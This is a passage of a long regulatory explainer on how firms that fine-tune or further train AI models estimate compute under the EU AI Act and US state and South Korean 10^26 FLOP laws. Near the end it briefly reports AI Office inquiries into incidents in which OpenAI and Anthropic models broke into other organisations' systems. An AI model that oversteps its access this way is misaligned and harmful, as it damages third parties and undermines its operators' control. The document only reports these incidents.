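Putting the original model in the wrong class is the more serious mistake, because the two fallbacks differ by a factor of 100. For example, a firm that counted Kimi K2's total parameters instead of its active ones would adopt the higher fallback, which is more compute than Moonshot used to pre-train the model. A firm that isn't sure of the class should use the lower fallback. Treating a model with systemic risk as an ordinary one gives a limit that is too strict, but a firm that exceeds the correct limit would then have prepared for the wrong duties.

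The guidelines also have no rule for repeated modifications. A firm that uses 20% of the original model's compute in spring and another 20% in autumn passes the one-third threshold only if the two runs are counted together. Adding them is safer, since the Commission's underlying question is how much the model has changed.

### Three worked cases

A firm that fine-tunes all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter open model on a billion tokens of its own documents uses 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP. It would have to train on almost 700 billion tokens to reach the lower fallback of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The firm can therefore record its own calculation without estimating the original model's compute.

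**Heavy further training of an open model.** Another firm starts from Llama 3.1-8B and trains it on 2 trillion tokens of text in a language the model handles badly. The firm uses

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP

The firm's compute is nearly three times the fallback limit, so the firm needs a figure for the original model. Meta used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and a third of that gives a limit of 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The firm has used 40% of this limit, so it isn't a provider under the test. That result would change only if Meta had reported more than twice the true number of tokens.

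The choice of method matters more if the firm continues training to 8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. This is well over the limit if the firm estimates the original model's compute by counting operations. If it instead uses Meta's chip-hours and assumes a standard 40% utilisation, it gets 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the original model and a limit of 7 × 10^23, and would conclude that it is under the limit.

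The insurance software firm that ran 64 H100 chips for a month is also in this middle range. Its 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP is twice the lower fallback but just over a quarter of the limit for Llama 3.1-8B.

**A closed model tuned through its maker's service.** A third firm uploads examples to the maker of a closed model. It doesn't know how much compute the tuning used, but it can estimate an upper limit. If the service processed 2 billion tokens, counting repeats, and the model has a trillion active parameters, more than three times the leaked figure for GPT-4, the tuning took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below both fallbacks. With a model of that size, the firm would need to process about 560 billion tokens to reach the fallback for systemic risk.

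The firm may not count as the modifier, because the Commission treats control over the parameters as a possible factor. If the maker keeps the parameters and runs the training, there is a good argument that the maker has modified its own model. The guidelines don't settle the point, so the upper limit is still worth recording.

### Composer 2, a modification far above the line

The Commission wrote in July 2025 that few modifications might currently meet its one-third test, which it called primarily forward-looking. Eight months later, the coding-software company Cursor released a modified model that almost certainly meets the test.

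Cursor launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software, in March 2026. Its launch post didn't mention that the model was built on another company's model. A developer then found an internal identifier for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's software, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, and a Cursor co-founder acknowledged the omission. Moonshot confirmed the base model in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 and says Cursor chose it after testing several qualities, including knowledge of code.

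Cursor first continued pre-training the model on a large body of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that imitate real sessions in its editor. Particle.news reports that Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor. Cursor therefore used about three times the original model's compute, or about nine times the one-third threshold.

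The executive's remark is rough and second-hand, and nobody outside Cursor knows what he counted. But it would have to be very wrong to change the result, because Cursor would fall below the one-third threshold only if the Kimi base accounted for at least three quarters of the total compute instead of one quarter.

Differences in counting are also unlikely to matter. The narrow definition may exclude the compute a model uses to generate answers during reinforcement learning, but Cursor would fall below a third only if this removed eight ninths of its compute. At two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it, the model would have to generate 24 tokens for every one it trained on, even if Cursor had done no further pre-training.

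The modification also changed what the model can do, at least in programming. Cursor ran both models in its own test set-up.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (work on a computer's command line) | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing faults in public code) | 65.1 | 73.7 |

The gain is largest on the test Cursor designed. Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on the last test, using its own set-up, so the improvement there may be close to zero.

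The argument that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose is open to Cursor but looks weak, especially for a model that began as a general one. The Commission's final guidelines count code as text and don't include coding among their examples of narrow models. An early Commission document did include it, which Hacker and Holweg criticise because code runs everything from medical devices to trading systems.

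Kimi K2.5's pre-training, including that of Kimi K2, took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If that is the quarter Robinson referred to, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 2.4 × 10^25. If he counted only the 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP that Moonshot used to turn Kimi K2 into K2.5, the total, including Kimi K2, is about 1.5 × 10^25. In either case, Composer 2 would be above the 10^25 line under the Commission's cumulative definition, which includes the compute behind reused parameters, although its base model appears to be below it.

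Cursor went further with its next version, Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. The newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, which is 5.7 times the compute used for the original and 17 times the threshold. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, and the test won't apply to that one because it doesn't modify an existing model.

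Two models from one well-funded company don't prove the Commission wrong that few modifications reach the one-third line. In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered fine-tuning to typically use 1% of pre-training compute, which is far below the line, whereas Composer 2 used about 300%. Reinforcement learning may make modifications above the line more common, because the model generates much of its own training material. Adding a third to Llama 3.1-8B's compute by ordinary training would take only about $340,000 of chip time, but it would also take 5 trillion tokens of text, which are harder to find than the money.

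### Small changes that matter and large ones that don't

The usual criticism of the test is that compute is a poor sign of how much a model's behaviour has changed. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a compute threshold for modifiers is relatively easy to measure and probably catches the firms with the most resources. But it misses changes that raise risk and use little compute, such as light fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. Firms can also stop just below the threshold or arrange their training to use less compute.

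Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech, which could make it much more dangerous with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original. They propose a hybrid test that keeps a compute threshold but adds "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the modification creates new risks or worsens existing ones.

Under the guidelines, the Commission considers whether a modification significantly changes the model, including its systemic risk, and the one-third compute threshold is only indicative. The Commission could therefore pursue a firm that used very little compute to strip the safeguards from a leading model. This is very unlikely for an ordinary fine-tune, but a firm that deliberately weakens a model's refusals can't rely on the compute test for protection.

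The main alternative is to test the original and modified models and measure how differently they behave. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), published by the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, proposes this approach. The Joint Research Centre (2025) says that the expert work behind this and five other studies informed the guidelines, although the studies don't represent the Commission's position.

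Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to measure the difference. The one they prefer scores each model's abilities in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the changes:

d = |change in domain 1| + … + |change in domain 4|

If one modification raises a single score by 2 points and another raises all four by 0.75, the distances are 2 and 3, so the broader change counts as larger. Distances also add up when successive modifications move the scores in the same direction, so a regulator could detect a firm that made several modifications, each too small to count by itself.

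The other measure compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would choose the same answer. If both get 80% of four-option questions right, their expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.71, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The full version uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options, which reveals changes that don't show up in the final answers.

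These measures can conflict with each other and with the compute test. For example, two models may have the same abilities overall but get different questions right. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad measure because general-purpose models are defined by their range, and they accept that a model improved at only a few tasks wouldn't count as new. Composer 2 might be such a model, even though it used nine times the compute threshold.

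Like compute, the measure that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer can miss the removal of a model's safeguards. The model can keep exactly the same abilities but become more likely to use them for harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, but leave this for future work. Comparing the original and modified models' answers to a set of questions about dangerous requests would probably detect the change today, if the regulator chose the right questions.

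Neither measure comes with a threshold, and Pacchiardi and colleagues regard setting one as a policy choice. They also discuss using compute and the amount of training data as easier substitutes for testing, and call for experiments on how well these predict changes in behaviour. Until somebody runs them, the Commission's one-third threshold is a guess about how compute relates to behaviour. Its one practical advantage over a behavioural test is that a firm can work out its own side of the comparison before it trains anything.

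## Laws that add the original model's compute to the modifier's own

California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to regulate the largest AI models. Their laws count a model's training compute cumulatively, so a downstream modifier may have to add the original developer's compute to its own. New York and Illinois largely copied California's definitions.

### California's wording

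SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model. The total includes compute from the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and other "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

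The statute doesn't specify whether the preceding model must be the developer's own. If it must, the rule only stops a company from splitting one long training process into stages that each fall below the threshold. If it can be another company's model, a modifier also has to count the compute that company used to train it.

A separate definition determines who has duties under the law. A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute for that model to meet the threshold. Because intended compute counts, a firm may need to work out whether it is a frontier developer before its training run ends.

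Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Only a large frontier developer, one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, also has the more demanding duties of publishing a safety framework and summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

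### Whose compute counts

Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether a modifier must count the original model's compute. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the California statute "seems to say yes", because it counts compute across all stages of training. He warns that this could cover companies the law wasn't aimed at, such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service.

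The newsletter Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, written before the bill passed, takes the opposite view, arguing that the person "(not someone else)" must have used 10^26 operations, so a large company could avoid the law by licensing another company's model and customising it. A reader objects in a comment that the rule on preceding models appears to count the original training run.

Law firms' summaries rarely clarify whether a modifier's compute total includes another developer's original run. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), for example, describes the total as covering the original run and any later changes, without specifying who did the original run.

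Both readings have support in the text. The word "used" does not naturally cover compute that another company consumed before the firm downloaded the model, and the legislature's findings mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. But the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original run, and this supports the broader reading. The narrower reading seems slightly stronger for California, but not strong enough for a firm to rely on without legal advice.

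SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, avoided the problem by giving fine-tuning its own threshold. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted as a new covered model, while one fine-tuned with less would have been a derivative of the original. A modifier could have used its own records to check whether it had crossed the threshold. Reaching it would cost about $42 million in H100 time, assuming 40% utilisation and a price of $2 an hour.

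Even under the broader reading, firms would have to produce the transparency report only for new or "substantially modified" frontier models. A firm that lightly fine-tunes a very large model could argue that its version is neither, though it would still have to report safety incidents.

Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. He wants California's Department of Technology to make this change, but the statute only lets the department recommend changes to the legislature, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a firm can tell in advance if the law covers it, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A rule that depends on another company's undisclosed compute does badly on all three.

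### New York, Illinois and South Korea

| Law | Compute threshold | In force | Limit on who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | 1 January 2026 | Main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | 1 January 2027 | Main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 | Mostly 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
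| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 | 22 January 2026 | Further technical criteria |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats California's wording on both points, including the phrase "the person has used", so the same two readings are possible. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It sets civil penalties for large frontier developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

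The amendment also removed a separate rule on distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Curl had suggested that officials might need to count a teacher model's compute towards its student, since a developer could otherwise train a large model and distil it into a small one below the threshold. Counting the teacher's compute would be harder to justify in New York now that legislators have removed the rule.

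Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, and the first to require annual independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois counts compute the same way as California but defines a frontier developer differently. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" using enough computing power to meet the threshold, and it omits California's words "the person has used".

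That removes the best textual argument for counting only the modifier's own compute. A firm could still argue that only computing power it used itself counts, but the Illinois wording better fits the broader reading, which adds the original model's compute. A firm that sells its model in all three states should therefore plan for the broader reading, unless the final Illinois Act or official guidance says otherwise.

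South Korea's decree designates systems trained with "cumulative compute of at least 10²⁶" FLOP as high-performance AI, according to Cooley (2026). Their operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout each system's life. ZwillGen explains that a system must also meet other criteria, including that it represents state-of-the-art technology. Few models are likely to qualify. (ZwillGen's summary mistakenly gives the threshold in operations per second.)

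"Cumulative" clearly means adding up the stages of training, but it is unclear from the word alone whether a modifier must include stages that another company ran. IAPP notes that the Act gives little detail on which firms in the supply chain have which duties. The decree and the science ministry's guidelines add some detail, though Baker Botts describes the guidelines as non-binding. Until the ministry clarifies the point, a cautious firm would include the original model's compute here too.

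### The sum and the direction of error

Let B be the original model's training compute and M the compute the modifier adds. On the broader reading, the modified model is above the American threshold if

B + M > 10^26

In South Korea, a total of exactly 10^26 is enough.

Suppose a database lists the original at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a firm adds 10^24, which costs about $1.4 million in H100 time on the same assumptions as before. Based on the published figure, the total is 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the threshold. The table shows what happens if the published figure is wrong.

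| True compute of the original | True total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^25 (the estimate was twice too high) | 2.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 5.0 × 10^25 (the estimate was right) | 5.1 × 10^25 | No |
| 1.0 × 10^26 (the estimate was half the true figure) | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10^26 (the estimate was a third of the true figure) | 1.51 × 10^26 | Yes |

Under these laws, the dangerous error is to underestimate the original model's compute. That error is harmless under the European one-third test, because it makes the modifier's estimated limit too low. A firm that sells in both markets therefore needs the low end of the estimated range for Europe and the high end for these laws.

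The firm crosses the threshold if the true figure is more than 1.98 times the estimate in this example. Even Epoch AI's best confidence label allows for an error of a factor of three. The chance that the total is above the threshold is about 15% for a figure labelled Confident and 37% for one labelled Speculative, as in the earlier example at half the European threshold.

The firm's own compute hardly affects these chances. The insurance software firm that ran 64 H100 chips for a month used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the 10^26 threshold. For such a firm, whether the total exceeds the threshold almost always depends on whether the original model already did. If it did, the firm can't bring the total below the threshold by using less compute for fine-tuning.

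Missing training stages also matter more under these laws. If a database gives 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, and reinforcement learning and other later stages made up a fifth of the true total, the original model used 10^26 FLOP. The American laws require more than 10^26, so any modification would push the total over the threshold.

The state laws name fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they don't give detailed counting rules like the European Commission's, and their definitions don't mention synthetic data. A modifier is safer counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data, though few original developers disclose enough to calculate it.

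### Why a fallback number can't fill the gap

The definitions in the three state laws give no substitute figure for a modifier to use when it can't find out the original model's compute. Copying the European fallback wouldn't work, because the state laws add the two amounts of compute, so a larger original leaves the modifier less room rather than more. Whatever limit a legislature set on the modifier's own compute, a large enough original could still push the total over 10^26.

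A legislature could instead exempt modifications below a fixed size, much as SB 1047 would have treated them as derivatives, but this would replace the combined compute total with a different test.

### What a cautious firm would use

A cautious firm would take the highest figure for B that the evidence reasonably supports, add its own compute, and check whether the total is below 10^26. If it has only a database figure and a label, it can multiply that figure by the label's factor. If the modification uses little compute, the published figure must then be below about 3.3 × 10^25 for Confident, 1.0 × 10^25 for Likely or 3.2 × 10^24 for Speculative. GPT-4's figure of 2.1 × 10^25, labelled Likely, is too high.

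Better evidence can justify a narrower range. Multiplying Llama 3.1-405B's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by three gives 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the 10^26 threshold. But Meta reported the total itself, and the highest estimate from its chip-hours and published utilisation rates is 4.7 × 10^25. With that estimate, a modifier could add another 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP before reaching the threshold, which would cost more than $70 million in H100 time.

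A firm can sometimes rule out a total above 10^26 without a published figure. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so reaching 10^26 by the simple rule would take

10^26 / (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 tokens

That is 160 trillion tokens, about ten times what Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2. Even if work outside the simple rule doubled the compute, Moonshot would still have needed 80 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A firm making a small modification to Kimi K3 can reasonably conclude that it is below the threshold, although it can't calculate the actual total.

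The same approach answers some of Curl's concerns. He notes that Alibaba didn't disclose the compute for Qwen, but outsiders have calculated about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B from what it did publish. Airbnb would have to add more than 9 × 10^25 FLOP to that model to cross the threshold. Curl also worries that companies such as Cursor could escape the law if only their own compute counts. If Cursor's share of Composer 2.5 was 85% and the rest was all the compute behind Kimi K2.5, the total was about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so Composer 2.5 is below the threshold whether or not Kimi K2.5's compute is included.

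As models grow, firms that modify them may find it harder to stay below compute thresholds that count the original model's training. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models currently exceed 10^26 FLOP, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Compute is harder to estimate for closed models because outsiders usually don't know the number of parameters or training tokens. An upper limit on the original model's compute can help under these laws, though it is of little use for the European test. An estimate of the developer's available chips can provide a useful limit if it is low enough. Anthropic has also stated that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, but the statement doesn't identify the exceptions, and a model right at that limit leaves no room for a modifier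 to add compute. A firm that can't find a low enough limit should plan as though the original is above the threshold.

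## Provider disclosure, company records and official registers

The best evidence of a model's training compute is the developer's record. The AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to keep one, but it makes the figure available to the authorities and not to firms that build on the model. A firm that modifies the model has to ask the developer for the figure, and needs good records of its own in case the developer refuses.

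### Who receives the compute figure

Article 53 of the Act requires two sets of documentation, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The provider gives the first set, on request, to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XI lists its contents, which include the computational resources used for training. The second set is for companies that build the model into their own AI systems. *Annex XII* sets its minimum contents, including the number of parameters and the type and origin of the training data. Annex XII does not mention training compute or the amount of data.

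Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, which sets out how precisely a provider records each item and who may see it.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
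| Parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training time | Days and chip-days | Range | No |
| Method of measuring compute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models it was built from | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even a national authority can't always apply the one-third test with the figure it receives. An entry of 10^24 FLOP could mean any amount from 10^24 to almost 10^25, so a third of it could be from 3.3 × 10^23 to almost 3.3 × 10^24.

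A firm building on the model gets even less information. It sees the total parameter count only as a range. One range runs from 100 to 500 billion, and the highest has no upper limit. Kimi K2 would appear as "more than a trillion", although it uses about 3% of its parameters for any one token. Even with an exact count, the firm couldn't calculate the training compute, because it doesn't get the number of training tokens.

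### Asking the developer

Companies that sign the code also agree to provide further information when a firm building on their model needs it to comply with the Act. They must answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. A firm that modifies a model can argue that it needs the compute figure to comply, because the figure determines whether it has a provider's duties. Article 53 supports a similar argument against developers that haven't signed, since the documentation it requires must enable firms building on a model to comply with their obligations.

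The argument is reasonable but far from certain to succeed. Both the code and the Act protect trade secrets, and both refer to firms that build a model into an AI system, which may leave out a firm that only retrains a model and passes it on. The Commission's guidelines also weaken the argument, because they give a developer's failure to communicate the figure as an example of when a modifier may have to estimate it. The Commission evidently expects some developers to withhold it.

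A developer is more likely to answer a smaller request. For the European test, the firm only needs a minimum figure for the original model's compute. The insurance software firm that used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP could ask whether the original took more than 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP under the Commission's narrow definition. If the developer says yes, the firm used less than a third of the original's compute, and the developer has revealed very little. The firm should also ask whether the original model counts as having systemic risk, because that determines which fallback threshold applies. For the American laws, the firm would ask whether the original used less than a stated amount.

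If a developer withholds information it owes, the firm can complain to the AI Office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a separate channel for such complaints, since the general complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can lead the AI Office to open an inquiry. A complaint about a missing parameter count would be stronger than one about a missing compute figure alone, which would be weak because *Annex XII* doesn't list compute.

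Firms shouldn't expect the largest developers to disclose much. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even through the mandatory summary of their training data, according to an AI Office official. The official said this in March, before the AI Office could enforce the rules.

### Open-source and older models

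Article 53 exempts some open-source models from both documentation requirements, but not models with systemic risk. To qualify, a model's licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and the provider must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model.

The exemption removes the duty to record training compute for some of the models that are easiest to modify, and a provider can qualify without publishing the number of training tokens.

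Many open-weight models don't meet the conditions, however. The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require a company to get further permission once it has more than a certain number of users. It also rules out licences that make a model free for academic use but paid for commercial use. Developers of models that don't qualify owe the full documentation, so a firm should read the licence before assuming that the developer has no records to share.

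Documentation for older models may not exist yet, because providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A firm that modifies Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, could ask for documents that Meta doesn't yet have to produce.

### A file that supports the firm's decision

A modifier below the one-third threshold isn't a provider under the test, so the Commission's documentation rules don't apply to it. It still needs to be able to explain why it thought they didn't apply. The simplest way to do this is to keep the records the Commission expects of a provider.

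| Item | What to keep | What providers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Source and date | The document or database used, with a saved copy of the entry and its notes | Describe the approach, and under the code keep old versions for ten years |
| What the figure counts | The training stages and base models it includes | Apply the narrow or the cumulative definition |
| Range | The lowest and highest plausible values | Document the uncertainties and judge the estimate accurate to within 30% |
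| Second method | An estimate from chips if the first counted operations, or the reverse | Document the method (one is enough) |
| The firm's own logs | Chips, hours, number format and tokens processed | Record training time in days and chip-days, under the code |
| Developer's letter | The question, its date and any reply | Explain approximations where precise information isn't available |

If an estimate changes, as Epoch AI's did for GPT-4.5, the saved copy shows the published number the firm relied on.

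The *Model Documentation Form* also has a line for a secure hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A firm that records the hash of the model it downloaded can prove which version it started from. This is useful for model families such as Llama 3, whose models differ widely in training compute.

An unanswered letter is also worth keeping, because it can help the firm justify using the fallback threshold. The letter is a sign that the firm couldn't know the original model's compute, and notes on a failed search for the token count are a sign that it couldn't estimate that compute.

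Suppose the insurance software firm started from Llama 3.1-8B. In its file, the firm would record both estimates of Meta's training compute, 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP from the parameter and token counts and 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP from the chip-hours. It would also explain that it used the lower estimate, which sets the stricter limit of 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The firm's logs show that it ran 64 H100s for 30 days. It estimated its own compute by assuming 40% utilisation, but it can drop that assumption by calculating what the chips would have done at full speed:

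64 × 30 × 86,400 seconds × (989 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

This is still below the limit, so the firm doesn't have to prove its utilisation. With 8-bit numbers, though, the peak speed doubles and the ceiling rises to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the limit. The firm would then need a measured rate or a count of its tokens.

A firm planning a run close to the limit needs more detail. Erben and colleagues suggest what a provider could send the Commission before a very large run: the chips reserved for each stage, the utilisation achieved in test runs, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the expected dates. They cite Meta's technical paper on Llama 3 as an example, although its information on the training data is incomplete. Providers whose first estimate falls below the systemic-risk threshold must keep monitoring their compute during training. A modifier should also keep monitoring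 its compute and add every later run to the file.

The Commission assesses each case individually, so it may still disagree with a provider's file. But according to Mondaq, it can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach, and a careful, dated estimate should make negligence harder to prove.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures or a recall, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine. A firm that already has that proof could resume using the system sooner.

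The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's company represents model providers in the EU and 29 August was a Saturday.

Mondaq describes two groups of requests. The first covered security, external evaluations and monitoring models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests. According to the account relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office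 wanted to know about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute or a request to a downstream modifier. The closest is Mätzler's, which says the requests show that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. That check is difficult without a compute figure, so some recipients may have had to supply one. There is no public sign yet of how the AI Office would treat a modifier's estimate of someone else's compute.

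### The official list of models with systemic risk

Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Some unofficial websites have claimed that a first list exists. The Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, sets out the duty and links to the guidelines but not to a list. Firms should treat the claims as unconfirmed until they find the list on a Commission website.

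The Article doesn't require the list to show training compute, so an official list might contain only names. A list of names would still help a modifier choose between the two fallback thresholds.

The Commission's list would be less useful as evidence of compute. Because the Act allows exceptions to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, a listed model could be below it and an unlisted one above it. A model could also be missing because its provider failed to notify the Commission.

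Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, so the AI Office already appears to have a working classification. A modifier that can't find an official list of these models can at least ask the developer whether it received the additional questions.

### Registers that would record compute

The Commission could get the compute figure to modifiers without a new law. Article 53 lets it amend Annexes XI and XII through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers the Act gives it. If it added training compute to *Annex XII*, providers would have to share the figure with firms that build on their models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Another delegated act could set a standard method of measurement to make different developers' figures comparable. Without a standard, providers using the *Model Documentation Form* are each asked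 to describe their own method.

A public register would help more firms, including those that need a figure before choosing a model. Developers' main objection would be that compute can expose trade secrets. If a register showed 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for a dense model with 100 billion parameters, a competitor could calculate that the developer had trained it on about 17 trillion tokens:

10^25 / (6 × 100 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

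The objection is fair for exact figures but much weaker for rough ones. National authorities already receive only an order of magnitude from the form. A register could publish only a minimum and a maximum for each model.

The AI Office could also keep the figures secret and tell a modifier only whether its planned run is above a third of the original's compute. It would have to limit the number of questions. A competitor who knew that a model had used between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP could use four well-chosen questions to narrow the range until its top was about 15% above its bottom.

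Erben and colleagues discuss a register that would record computers rather than models. Regulators could map large computing clusters and their owners using company announcements, disclosure rules and reports of chip sales. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second. The study also describes rules that would make cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks have to identify their customers.

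A register of large computing clusters would help regulators find undeclared training runs. It would be of little use to a firm modifying someone else's model, because the size of a developer's cluster gives only an upper limit on the compute used to train a model. It would also be hard to enforce from Europe, which has only a minority of the large clusters.

### Checking a declared figure

A figure from a developer or an official register can still be wrong, and a developer just above a threshold has a reason to understate its training compute. Erben and colleagues describe several ways for a regulator to check reported figures.

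The easiest check is to require both a count of operations and an estimate based on the chips used, and to investigate if they differ by more than a factor of ten. The regulator could add a third estimate based on energy. If a developer reports 1,000 megawatt-hours, and each H100 with its share of the servers and cooling draws 1.25 kilowatts, that energy would supply 800,000 chip-hours, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Both the power draw and the utilisation are assumptions. The form lets a developer omit the energy figure if its cloud company won't supply the data.

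A tolerance of a factor of ten is too loose to enforce a compute threshold. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9 × 10^24, less than half the true figure, and pass the check. But a stricter limit could wrongly implicate honest developers, since Meta's published data for Llama 3.2 1B produce two estimates that differ by a factor of about ten. A developer that falsified all its inputs consistently would pass under either limit. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's own statements can't rule out fraud.

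Benchmark scores are harder to inflate, so the study suggests using them for spot checks on models whose reported compute is well below the threshold. In Epoch AI's tests, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so it could expose a large understatement of compute but not a small one.

Records from cloud companies would be stronger evidence because they come from someone other than the developer. Cloud companies already track which chips each customer uses and for how long, so that they can bill for them. These records show the most compute a customer could have used, but measuring the exact amount requires more detailed data. A developer could also split its training between several cloud companies, and the records are less independent if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. Because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, the study suggests a voluntary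 scheme in which developers request the data from their cloud company and submit it as proof.

Employees could also report their company for giving false figures. The Act extends EU whistleblower protections to them, and the AI Office now runs an anonymous reporting tool. Chips that keep tamper-resistant records of the computation they perform would give the most certainty, but the technology isn't ready and would need international agreement.

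A modifier that rents its chips can already use cloud records for its own half of the comparison. It can ask the cloud company for a signed statement of the chip type, the number of chips and the hours, and file it with its own logs.
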